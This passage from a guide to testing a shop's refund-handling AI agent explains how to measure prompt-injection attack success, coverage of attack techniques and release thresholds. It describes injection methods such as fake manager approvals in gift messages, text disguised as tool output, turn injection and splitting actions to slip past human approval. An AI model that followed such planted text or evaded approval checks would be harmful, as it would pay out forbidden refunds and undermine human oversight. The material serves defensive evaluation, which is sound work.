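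The shop can reuse the two figures for a new version of the agent only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how a comparison can otherwise mislead. Suppose that half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and that the judge is 80% accurate on both. It catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. The measured success rates are then 46% and 60%, although the systems are equally vulnerable.

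The choice of judge has also changed which of two real models looked more vulnerable to an attack. In published results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%. The shop should therefore label some new transcripts whenever it changes the agent's model or starts using a new kind of attack.

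### Three meanings of attack success rate

Even with perfect scoring, the same set of attacks can produce very different success rates. The shop's tests might give these results:

| Rate | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | The share of all attempts that succeed | 8 of 4,000 attempts produce a forbidden refund (0.2%) |
| Per attack, repeated word for word | The share of runs in which one fixed attack succeeds | One gift message works in 15 of 50 runs (30%) |
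| Per scenario, within an attempt budget | The share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds | 3 of 20 scenarios fail within 200 attempts each (15%) |

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times, with GPT-4o as the attacker, target and judge. Many of the attacks almost never worked, but another group worked much more often. Running each attack once would have given about the same average success rate without revealing that group. Freenor and colleagues then used pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates to improve the attacking model's instructions. This produced stronger attacks than choosing the pairs from single runs.

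The shop's risk and the way it fixes the failures both depend on how successes are spread across the attacks. Suppose 100 attacks have an average success rate of 5%. If each attack works 5% of the time, someone who repeats any one of them 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If five always work and 95 never do, repeating an attack doesn't help the attacker, and the shop can start by studying those five.

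### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 0.05% of attempts. At that rate, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%.

Comparing success rates is therefore misleading when the attacks had different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method drew 392 replies to each request and effectively needed only one to succeed, while the older method got a single reply. To see how much repetition achieves by itself, they sent Llama 2 7B requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the model's randomness set high. The judge marked at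 least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best reached 88% on the same model with a slightly different judge. A builder who wants to know whether a sophisticated attack is worth the effort should first try repeating a simple one.

The formula gives only a rough guide because attempts are rarely independent and some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the shop has 20 hostile scenarios with an average success rate of 5% per attempt. If the rate is 5% in each, about 99% of the scenarios will fail within 100 attempts. If one scenario always fails and the other 19 never do, the share of scenarios that fail stays at 5% however many attempts the attacker makes. The formula also overestimates the risk when an attacker keeps rewording one trick, since those attempts tend to fail together. It underestimates the risk when an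 attacker learns from each failure. To make a claim about 100 attempts, the shop should run 100 attempts rather than extrapolate from a few.

A judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly reports a success in 3% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, a scenario with 200 failed attempts has a 99.8% chance of at least one false success. Almost every such scenario would seem to contain a successful attack even if none had worked. For long searches, the shop needs a checker to confirm each reported success, or a person to confirm it by reading the transcript.

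For ordinary customers, the corresponding measure is τ-bench's pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs. If the runs are independent, this equals p^k, where p is the chance of success in a single run. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. By the same formula, an agent that resists 99.95% of attacks has about a 61% chance of resisting 1,000 in a row.

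The shop should calculate pass^k for each scenario and then average the results. Suppose the agent always succeeds in half of its scenarios and succeeds half the time in the others. Its average success rate is again 75%, but its average chance of three successes in a row is (1 + 0.125) / 2, or 56%.

### Luck in the search for attacks

Two runs of the same automated attacker can also find very different numbers of faults, because the attacker makes random choices whose sequence depends on a number called the random seed. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, examined this in 28 runs against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. The agent could read files, send email and run commands, and some of the files contained planted instructions. For the attacker, they adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that records the situations it has reached, returns to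 the promising ones and explores from there.

The software recorded a finding whenever the agent did something that looked dangerous. Only some were verified attacks, in which planted text led directly to a dangerous action that succeeded. Across the experiments, 70–90% of the findings were false alarms.

Bhatt and colleagues ran two versions of the search with five seeds each. Each run produced between 0 and 16 findings. One version averaged 1.8 findings (standard deviation 1.3) and the other averaged 4.6 (standard deviation 6.0). Bhatt and colleagues call this an eightfold spread, although the best run found only about 3.5 times its version's average. The averages differ by only about one standard error, so five seeds weren't enough to show which version was better, though someone who ran only the luckiest seed would have confidently picked the second.

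The experiments also tested reward shaping, which gives the search extra points for apparent progress. Used alone, it produced 18 findings, all false positives. Targeted prompts produced 13 findings and one verified attack. The search with the most findings found no real attacks, which is a good reason not to judge a search by its number of findings. The results are weaker evidence that reward shaping is harmful in general, because the experiments used a single seed.

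Averages seemed to settle after three or four seeds in this study, but only in one ordering of the five. When the shop compares two attackers or two versions of its agent, it should run several seeds for each and report the range as well as the average.

### What a comparable result has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a rate measures and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and method of attack. Bin Safi adds practical details, such as the judge's exact instructions and how often it used each label. Applied to the shop, their advice leads to a record like this:

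| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Version 14 of the refund agent, with its model, system prompt, tools, filters and settings |
| Scenarios | 20 hostile scenarios, written from the list of threats before testing began |
| Meaning of success | The database shows a refund that the policy forbids |
| Attacker | The model's name and instructions; it writes the gift message and chat messages, and sees the agent's replies and tool calls |
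| Attempt budget | Three separate searches per scenario, each with up to 200 attempts |
| Result | Attacks succeeded in 2, 3 and 5 of the 20 scenarios in the three searches |
| Scoring | A checker for refunds; for false promises, the judge's name, instructions, label counts and measured error rates |
| Excluded runs | 31 runs lost to server errors, excluded before scoring |
| Ordinary requests | The same version completed 91% of valid requests |

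Even a clear published rate may not be comparable to the shop's. Oathout and colleagues report that the worst of six models produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, while the two best stayed under 1%. Each prompt was a single message written by a person, and a judge scored the reply. The six models' rates can therefore be compared with one another, but not with the shop's, because the shop's attacker gets 200 attempts at a refund.

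If the shop changes its judge, it can rescore last month's stored transcripts, but it has to run the old version again if it increases the attempt budget. The shop should save the result, transcript and seed of every attempt, because a single percentage can't later be converted from one definition of failure rate to another.

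## Measuring coverage

The shop's records now show how often its agent failed the tests, but not what the tests left out. All 4,000 attack attempts might have used the same few tricks.

In ordinary software, programmers can count how many lines of code their tests ran, but conversations have no comparable natural unit. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, calculate that a text of 50 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ different forms. No one could test a noticeable share of them. Coverage therefore has to mean the share of items tested from a list that somebody wrote, and the figure depends on the list. The shop's 30 pairwise tests, for example, cover every pair of values but at most 35% of the three-way combinations.

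### Tried and broken

The shop's results might look like this:

| List | Tried | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks (six intents in four account states) | 24 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Customer behaviours | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| The agent's tools | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Attack techniques | 20 of 34 | 4 of 34 |
| Harmful consequences, from the list of threats | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

An item counts as tried if at least one test exercised it, and as broken if at least one test on it failed. The "tried" column shows that no test exercised 14 of the techniques or three of the consequences. The "broken" column shows where the agent needs repairs. A report of "100% coverage" alone might mean only that the shop's tests had called all four tools.

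Neither column proves that an item is safe. A technique counts as tried after a single weak attempt. An item may remain unbroken because it is secure, or because the attacker was too weak or had too few attempts. The number of broken items therefore depends on both the attacker and the agent, so the shop can use it to compare two versions of the agent only if it keeps the attacker, the list and the budget the same. The count also gives every item equal weight, although a leaked address matters more than a rude reply.

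Chopra and colleagues evolved their personas using a coverage score based on a sample of real conversations rather than a list, so the score doesn't account for any behaviour missing from the sample.

### Branching from saved conversations

A simulated customer usually says whatever is most probable, so rerunning a scenario often produces much the same conversation. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, present a method from IBM called DIVERT that tries to get more variety out of the same number of runs:

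1. The software runs some complete conversations. Before each customer message, it saves the whole state of the test, including the messages so far, the database and the random seed.
2. A language model reads a finished conversation and picks the customer message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most.
3. A model writes three alternatives to that message. They should keep the customer's goal but challenge the agent in a new way.
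4. A small program turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects the alternative least similar to the original.
5. The software restores the state saved just before that point, sends the new message and lets the conversation continue. Later rounds can branch from the new conversation too.

In one airline test, a customer wanted to cancel a booking but had no proof of insurance. The agent followed the policy by passing the case on without cancelling the booking. In the branch, the customer gave an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the booking even though the airline's own record showed no insurance. This is a useful find because a dishonest customer could easily make up such a number.

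Nakash and colleagues tested the method in τ-bench's airline, retail and telecom settings. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as both agent and customer. The table compares equal numbers of conversations, 12 per task. Its figures are averages across the three settings, which have a mean of about 93 tasks.

| How the 12 conversations were made | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
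|---|---|---|
| 12 complete conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 complete and 4 branches, with no special instruction to the customer | 15.1 | 75 |
| 8 complete and 4 branches, with a deliberately different message | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, using the most different of three messages | 16.2 | 81 |

The full method found 19% more failures per token, but only 4% more failing tasks. Part of the gain per token comes from skipping the greetings and identity checks at the start. In the airline tasks, a branch used about 3,300 agent tokens and a complete conversation about 4,100. Branching alone (second row) saves tokens but finds failures in fewer tasks, because each branch reuses an opening the software has already explored. The new messages provide the extra coverage, and choosing the most different message adds just one task.

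Three extra tasks is a small gain, but the agent had already failed at least once in 78 of about 93 tasks without branching, which left only about 15 for a better method to find. Testing an agent that fails less often would be more informative. For the shop, the saving in tokens is probably reason enough to try branching, since its software already restores the database between runs.

### How many failures belong to the simulator

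The new messages might also make the simulated customer stray from its goal. To check this, Nakash and colleagues used a model to evaluate more than 700 pairs of messages from the airline tasks. It labeled 25.3% of the branched messages as missing the customer's goal, compared with 28.1% of the originals. Branching therefore doesn't seem to make the customer stray more often, but about a quarter of the messages missed the goal with or without it.

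The share of failures that were false may be lower than a quarter, because the judge saw one message at a time and may have marked down a harmless answer to an identity question, and because many errors by simulated customers don't affect the result. But the judge was the same model that played the customer, so it might share the customer's misunderstandings. As a rough comparison, the judge in J-tau attributed 18% of the same agent's failures to the simulated customer, although a different model played the customer there. If the share in DIVERT's tests were similar, most of the failures would be real, but the false ones would far outnumber the three tasks the method gained.

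The shop should therefore have someone read each branch that reveals a new failing task before counting it. It should also leave branches out of its estimated failure rate. The software chose the messages in those branches because they were likely to cause trouble, so the agent will probably fail more often there than with ordinary customers.

### Success rate and variety in attacks

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) shows how repetitive attacks can be even when their success rate is high. For its attacker, which was developed mainly at Google, a weakness is a combination of a harmful consequence, a method of manipulation and a place where an outsider can plant text. One combination for the refund agent is a late refund obtained through a fake staff approval in a gift message. It counts once, however many attacks of that kind succeed.

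ASPIRE begins by reading the descriptions of the agent's tools. It works out where planted text could enter and which tools could do harm, and draws the possible routes between them as a graph. Each test adds evidence to the graph. In one illustration, the agent read a planted calendar entry in four tests out of four and sent an email because of it in two, while a confirmation step blocked another route. Two model-driven roles use the graph to propose tests. The "explore" role looks for new consequences, places and routes, while the "exploit" role repairs near misses and varies attacks that have worked. He and colleagues also ran each role alone:

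| Roles used | Tests that succeeded | Distinct weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A builder who compared the first two rows by success rate alone would choose the search that found fewer than a third as many weaknesses. The same problem affects the choice of a defence. Against ASPIRE, the PIGuard filter lowered the success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. Yet *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct weaknesses and PIGuard only 12.5%. Neither defence reduced the number of manipulation methods that worked.

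Even a count of distinct items can hide a lopsided result. Suppose 100 successful attacks on the shop produce four consequences, with 97 late refunds and one each of the others. The coverage is four out of four, the same as if each consequence had occurred 25 times. ASPIRE's evaluation therefore also measures evenness, using normalised entropy:

evenness = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

Here pₖ is the share of successes in category k, and K is the number of categories. An even split scores 1, while the shop's lopsided result scores about 0.12. ASPIRE's evenness across consequences was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Both attackers reached most of the places where text could be planted, so a list of those places alone would have made them look about equally thorough.

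Older attack methods rarely succeeded in these tests. Two published attack programs and a general-purpose attacking agent succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests against Gemini 3.7 Flash, though the published programs still worked well against older models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a public attack program broke only 2 of 80 scenarios, and changing its number of turns didn't seem to help. In the same study, the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks from a stronger attacker limited to 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest query budget. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July 2026.

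The gap between 0.7% and 52.4% still exaggerates ASPIRE's advantage. The older programs had to work with the benchmark's fixed user requests, whereas ASPIRE also wrote the user's request. For example, it could write a request to review a calendar and handle any follow-ups, which encourages the agent to act on a planted entry. The shop's attackers can't choose what other customers ask, but among thousands of customers, someone will probably ask a question that helps an attacker. The shop could therefore let its attacking model write the customer's request too, as long as the shop reports those results separately.

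### A taxonomy of attack techniques

ASPIRE works out its own categories for each agent, so builders of different agents can't compare their totals. Public collections of prompt injections don't solve this, because more than 20 of them use incompatible labels. Some classify attacks by the attacker's goal, others by where the text appears or how a program generated it.

Damianakis and Psounis propose PIAtlas, a common list that classifies attacks only by how the text manipulates the model. They start from six decisions that a model, in effect, makes before acting on a text: how to read it, which source to attribute it to, whether it contains an instruction, how strong the reasons to comply are, what the situation is, and what form of response to give. Each class of attack interferes with one of these decisions. The examples in the table are gift messages that an attacker might write to get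 a late refund.

| What the attacker manipulates | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | An order to disregard the 30-day limit | 7 | 26 |
| The apparent source | Text laid out like a result from the order tool | 5 | 14 |
| How easily a filter can read the text | An instruction in code or in another language | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | A claim that a manager has approved the refund | 7 | 32 |
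| The situation | A statement that this is only a simulation | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the response | An order to begin the reply with "Refund approved" | 3 | 18 |

The version used for AutoPI has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Real attacks often combine several techniques. The median hand-picked attack in the public collections uses three from two classes.

The attacker AutoPI works through this list. For each scenario, it first tries the benchmark's standard attack, if there is one. A language model then writes one attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques, using the definition and an example. If none works, a judge uses the transcripts to diagnose why each attack failed, and the model rewrites each of the 132 attacks up to three times without changing its sub-technique. That makes at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per scenario. In the published tests, the search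 stopped at the first success in each scenario.

Damianakis and Psounis compared it with other adaptive attackers on AgentDojo, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner uses a library of strategies it built beforehand, and Climbing the Hill is a model trained by reinforcement learning. In the last column, every attacker has the same amount of compute, including what it used for training. The coverage figures come from separate, mostly longer runs.

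| Attacker | Techniques that worked | Sub-techniques that worked | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the list | 31 of 34 | 78 of 132 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, only rewriting the standard attack | 20 of 34 | 35 of 132 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 of 34 | 48 of 132 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 of 34 | 38 of 132 | 84.1% |

Climbing the Hill broke the most scenarios but used a narrow set of tricks, and more than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. The two versions of AutoPI show the same trade-off. The version that rewrites a strong attack breaks more scenarios, while the version that works through the list finds more ways to break them.

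The result could be circular, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list used to measure its coverage. To reduce this problem, Damianakis and Psounis had another model label every attacker's successes from the text alone. They also compared equal samples of 98 successes. AutoPI still led, but by much less, with an average of 22.9 techniques against PIMiner's 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the list, AutoPI led in scenarios that the standard attack couldn't break, but PIMiner tied with it or did better across all scenarios. There is therefore strong evidence that AutoPI covers more of its own list, but weaker evidence that its attacks are more varied in general.

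Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the hardest target, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, compared with 5 for each of the two trained attackers and 4 for the standard attack alone. Its successful attacks used 9 techniques, down from 31 against Qwen. Most of that drop is due to the stronger target, but stricter labelling and the smaller sample also contributed. A low "broken" figure can therefore mean that the target resists attacks well.

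The shop could afford one pass through the list. Making 132 attempts in each of its 20 hostile scenarios would take 2,640 conversations and cost about $400 at the 2025 price of 15 cents each. The shop should let the search continue after a success, because stopping at an early one would leave the rest of the list untried.

### Why partial testing overstates robustness

A determined attacker can keep looking for the technique that works best. Damianakis and Psounis turn this into a short argument. Let R꜀ be the share of scenarios in which an agent resists the best attacker that uses only class c. If S is the set of classes that the testers tried and C is the set of all classes, then

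min R꜀ over S ≥ min R꜀ over C

Suppose the refund agent resists four classes of attack in 95% of scenarios, a fifth in 90% and a sixth in 60%. Testers who leave out the sixth class will report a worst case of 90% instead of 60%. Standard agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six classes, so they can miss the one the agent resists least.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested a defence that looks for and removes planted text meant to redirect the agent's task. The defence cut the success rate of the familiar kind of attack, which changes the agent's objective, to 2.4%. Two other kinds of attack still succeeded 9.5% and 12.1% of the time. A builder who tested only the familiar kind would have underestimated the highest of these rates by a factor of five.

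Giving an attacker every technique doesn't guarantee that it will test each one properly. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. With 150 attempts per scenario, a general adaptive attacker failed to break Gemini 3.8 Flash in 60% of scenarios. When Google limited it to turn injection, which disguises planted text as a new message in the conversation, the attacker failed in only 36%. The general attacker could also have used turn injection, but apparently used too many of its attempts on other techniques. This is one result for one model, but it shows how a technique can count as tested even when the test misses how dangerous it is.

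For its most serious threats, the shop should therefore allot a separate number of attempts to each class of attack and report each class's success rate separately. If 200 attempts per scenario are too few to divide among six classes, it could try each class a few times and use the remaining attempts on the one that comes closest to succeeding.

### When more attacks train a weaker defence

Variety also matters when a developer uses successful attacks to train a model. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, who ran two attack programs on the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy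 of the model on each program's attacks and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

PISmith's collection was larger but produced the weaker defence. Under the most successful of the three attacks, the copy trained on it failed in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), while the other copy failed in 11 (27.5%). With so few tasks, a simple calculation gives a margin of error of about 21 points on that 20-point difference, but the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The failure rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers picked tasks where simple attacks already worked on the untrained model.

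The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Both attack programs earn a reward for variety in wording, which RL-Hammer learned to get by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers' system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives an extra reward for new techniques. Once models had been trained with PIPETTE, attackers that rewrote their attempts about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so the improvement can't all be due to more varied attacks.

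*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026), an earlier study from the same three universities, found a similar but milder effect. The researchers trained a model on extra attacks that mostly followed two templates. The average success rate of unfamiliar attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one unfamiliar family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Narrow training can therefore reduce an agent's overall vulnerability while making it more vulnerable to a particular kind of attack.

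The shop doesn't train its model, but it could make the same mistake when it writes filter rules or hires a testing firm. If a firm reports thousands of successful attacks, the shop should ask how many different techniques the attacks used and how many different consequences they had.

### Estimating what remains unseen

The shop can estimate how much its attacker still has to find. Suppose staff label 200 successful attacks by technique, and 12 of those attacks used a technique that appears only once in the whole set. The estimated chance that the next success will use a new technique is

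chance of a new technique ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

Here f₁ is the number of techniques seen exactly once and n is the number of successes. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It works because each of the 200 attacks can be treated as if it came after the other 199. For 12 of the 200, the technique would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199.

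At 6%, the shop could expect about one new technique in the next 17 successes, so the search would be worth continuing. The figure is rough, with a margin of error of nearly five percentage points if six other techniques appeared exactly twice. It also doesn't measure how many techniques remain or how much harm they could do.

More importantly, the 6% applies only to further successes by the same attacker, working in the same way. If an attacker used one trick 200 times, no technique would appear exactly once, and the formula would give 0%, which would show only that the attacker was stuck. Successes from one long search tend to be copies of each other for the same reason, so the shop should count at most one from each search.

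In the AutoPI comparison, no single attacker succeeded with every technique on the list. AutoPI worked through the list and got 31 techniques to work against Qwen. Each of the other three, including appeals to emotion, worked for at least one other attacker. The shop could therefore run a second attacker of a different design and count how many of its successful techniques the first one missed.

### Attacks that nobody has listed

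A list of techniques includes only those somebody has thought of, so the shop could try all 34, report full coverage and still miss the attack that costs it the most money.

One reply is that PIAtlas derives its classes from the decisions a model has to make, rather than just collecting known tricks, so a new trick should fit into one of them. Damianakis and Psounis treat this as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove, and they have set criteria for adding and removing classes. That is a reasonable way to maintain a list, but it gives the shop limited reassurance, because a new trick might fit into a class the shop had already marked as tried, and the coverage figure wouldn't change.

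Another reply is to let the list grow during the search. He and colleagues at Waterloo have a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, then use a mathematical method to reduce the descriptions to a small set of basic elements. If the known elements explain a new attack poorly, the attacker earns a larger reward, and if the attack also succeeds, its strategy is added to the collection. They compare strategies because rewording an attack can leave its strategy unchanged, and two attacks with similar meanings can mislead an agent in different ways. In a trial, this reward made the attacks steadily less like the earlier ones. The success rate of one unfamiliar kind of attack against the trained model fell from 50% to 20% with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The final rates differ by only 5 points, however, so the trial is better evidence that the method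 finds new strategies than that it produces a stronger defence.

A search can also start from the application instead of a list of techniques. *MUZZLE*, an automated attacker for web-browsing agents, found 44 distinct attacks, some in classes that earlier work hadn't described. Three passed from one web application to another. PIAtlas would have no separate entry for these because it deliberately leaves out how text reaches the agent. The shop therefore needs a list of entry points as well as a list of techniques, and some of its human testers should work without seeing either list.

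A ready-made list may also become less useful for inventing attacks as attacking models improve. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a database of known strategies helped weaker attackers more than stronger ones. The shop would still need the list to record what its attacker had tried.

The list of consequences is probably the best protection against unlisted techniques, and it is much shorter than the list of techniques. The refund agent has four tools, and the shop can write down the harm each could do. Even an attack that nobody has imagined must use one of those tools to take money, and the checker will detect a forbidden refund whatever words produced it. False promises and other harmful replies are harder to list in advance, so the shop should include an "other" row in each of its lists and have someone read every failure that ends up there.

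## Deciding on release and testing again after changes

Suppose the shop fixes the faults it found, tests the new version in 300 fresh conversations with simulated customers, and sees no failures. It then has to decide whether the agent is good enough to release.

### What a clean result allows

If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

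(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean conversations, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than about 1% of the time. At 100,000 conversations a month, that could still mean up to about 1,000 failures. To bring the limit down to 100 failures a month, the shop would need 3,000 clean conversations, which would cost $450 at the 2025 price of 15 cents each.

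The real limit is often higher. If the 300 conversations came from 30 scenarios run ten times each, and most faults depend on the scenario, the shop has only 30 pieces of evidence. It can then conclude only that at most about 10% of such scenarios always fail. A judge that misses one failure in ten raises the 1% limit to 1.1%. Testing version after version until one passes also weakens the result. If ten successive versions each fail 1% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them gets through 300 conversations without a failure. The shop should therefore choose the version and the number of conversations before running the final test.

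*Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to situations that are new to an agent. After 150 conversations in a row without a new situation, fewer than 2% of future conversations should contain one. The count has to start again when the mix of tasks changes. In January, for example, the shop may hear from many people who want to return gifts somebody else ordered. If no simulated customer tried this, the earlier result doesn't apply to those conversations.

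No such limit exists for attackers, because they choose what to send. If 4,000 attack attempts all fail, the rule of three gives a success rate below 0.075%, but only for further attempts by the same attacker working in the same way. The estimate doesn't cover a person who thinks of a better attack. In OpenAI's tests of dots, 16,600 attack emails failed, which by the same rule puts that attacker's success rate below 0.02%, yet human testers still found weaknesses.

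*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that estimates how likely each attack in a test set is to work, because an attack that fails once may still work one time in 10,000. The highest probabilities grow predictably as the set gets larger. The method can use the growth between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of 1,000 attacks to forecast how likely the most dangerous of 100,000 is to work. The forecasts were accurate for several kinds of harmful behaviour, but they depend on later attacks coming from the same source as the tested ones. They could help the shop estimate what happens when thousands of people try familiar tricks, but not when someone invents a new one.

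### Thresholds by severity

The shop can set a separate pass mark for each kind of failure, so that a rude reply doesn't count the same as a leaked address. To set each mark, it can decide how many of those failures it could tolerate in a month, then calculate how many test conversations without one it needs.

| Failure | Most the shop would accept in 100,000 conversations | Conversations needed without this failure |
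|---|---|---|
| A confusing reply | 2,000 | 150 |
| Refusal of a valid refund | 500 | 600 |
| A forbidden refund under $100 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Another customer's address revealed | 1 | 300,000 |

An agent's failure rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. An agent that pays a forbidden refund in 0.05% of conversations, half the accepted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer. Allowing up to two failures in 6,300 conversations supports the same limit and gives this agent about a 39% chance of passing.

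*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes the thresholds used for a company's internal marketing assistant. A version could go ahead if it completed at least 80% of its tasks, kept track of earlier research in 90% of the relevant tests, passed 95% of safety tests, cited evidence in 80% of the answers that needed it, and delivered 95% of its replies within 15 seconds. A version that narrowly missed a threshold was held for staff to review. The software rejected a version outright if any measure fell below 70% of its target.

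Over 38 test runs, this procedure rejected two versions, both because too few answers cited evidence. It would have approved both without that measure. This is a good argument for separate thresholds, although it comes from one product. In a check of 60 cases, a model judge agreed with the automatic decisions only slightly more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge couldn't detect slow replies or requests sent to the wrong internal component, but it flagged poor content that the automatic checks had missed.

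Maiorano's thresholds would be too lenient for an agent that pays refunds. One safety test in 20 can fail, and a version that failed 30% of its safety tests would only go to staff for review. The shop should stop a release after any confirmed leak or forbidden refund, and use percentage thresholds only for less serious failures.

### Limiting the agent instead of testing more

Testing whether each new version meets the shop's limit on leaked addresses would take 300,000 conversations and cost $45,000. It would be much cheaper to make the order tool return only the logged-in customer's orders, and programmers can check that restriction with ordinary software tests. The same applies to any rule that a program can enforce from the tool call and the database, such as the 30-day limit. More conversations are worth paying for when the rule concerns wording or judgement.

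An employee can approve actions that need judgement and are hard to undo, such as a refund to a different card, and the shop can measure how often the agent needs this approval. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions about patients' medical records and state how confident they are. Their method tries different rules for sending cases to a clinician, picks the one that needs the least human review to reach a target reliability, and then tests that rule on new cases. On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of cases correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A builder who compared only the models' accuracy would have expected them to need about the same staff time.

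The calculation depends on reviewers doing their job well, and attackers can interfere with that. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of attacks by the company's red team on agents already in use. The weakness the team exploited most consistently was that human approval could be bypassed. Sometimes the team sent so many requests that people approved them without thinking. In other cases it split a harmful action into small steps that each looked harmless, or influenced an agent that decided for itself when to ask for approval. Microsoft gives no success rates, so these findings don't show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

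Microsoft recommends that ordinary software decide when an action needs approval, and that approval be stricter for actions that are harder to reverse or could do more damage. The approval screen should describe the actual tool call, because a manipulated agent may misrepresent its request. The shop's employee should see "$140 to a card ending 2291, order delivered 40 days ago", taken from the database, rather than the agent's summary that "the customer qualifies for an exception".

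### What to run after each change

Discord began requiring an evaluation for every change to a prompt or workflow in its chatbot Clyde, according to Promptfoo, whose software it used. Running every test each time would be slow, so the shop can have a quick suite for small changes and a full one for large changes:

| | When to run it | What it contains | Cost at 15 cents a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
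| Quick suite | After every change | 30 pairwise scenarios and 40 past failures, the latter three times each | About $23 |
| Full suite | After a change to the model, system prompt or tools, and before a major release | All 360 ordinary scenarios five times each, and 4,000 attack attempts | About $870 |

A change to a tool's description belongs in the second row, even if the tool works as before, because the model reads the description. Microsoft advises builders to treat these descriptions as code and to pin the versions of any that come from outside sources.

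The shop can't require every test in the quick suite to pass, because even with a 2% failure rate, a suite of 150 conversations will contain at least one failure about 95% of the time. A better rule is to repeat each failed scenario several times on both the old and the new version, and stop the change if the new one does worse. A forbidden refund should still stop the release immediately.

Each confirmed failure becomes a permanent test. Before closing the case, the shop should reproduce the fault, repair it and run the scenario enough times to check the repair. If the fault appeared in 30% of runs, nine clean runs give 95% confidence that its rate is now below 30%. If it appeared in 5% of runs, it takes 59 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%. Three runs in the quick suite will usually catch the return of a frequent fault but miss a rare one, so rare faults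 need more runs in the full suite.

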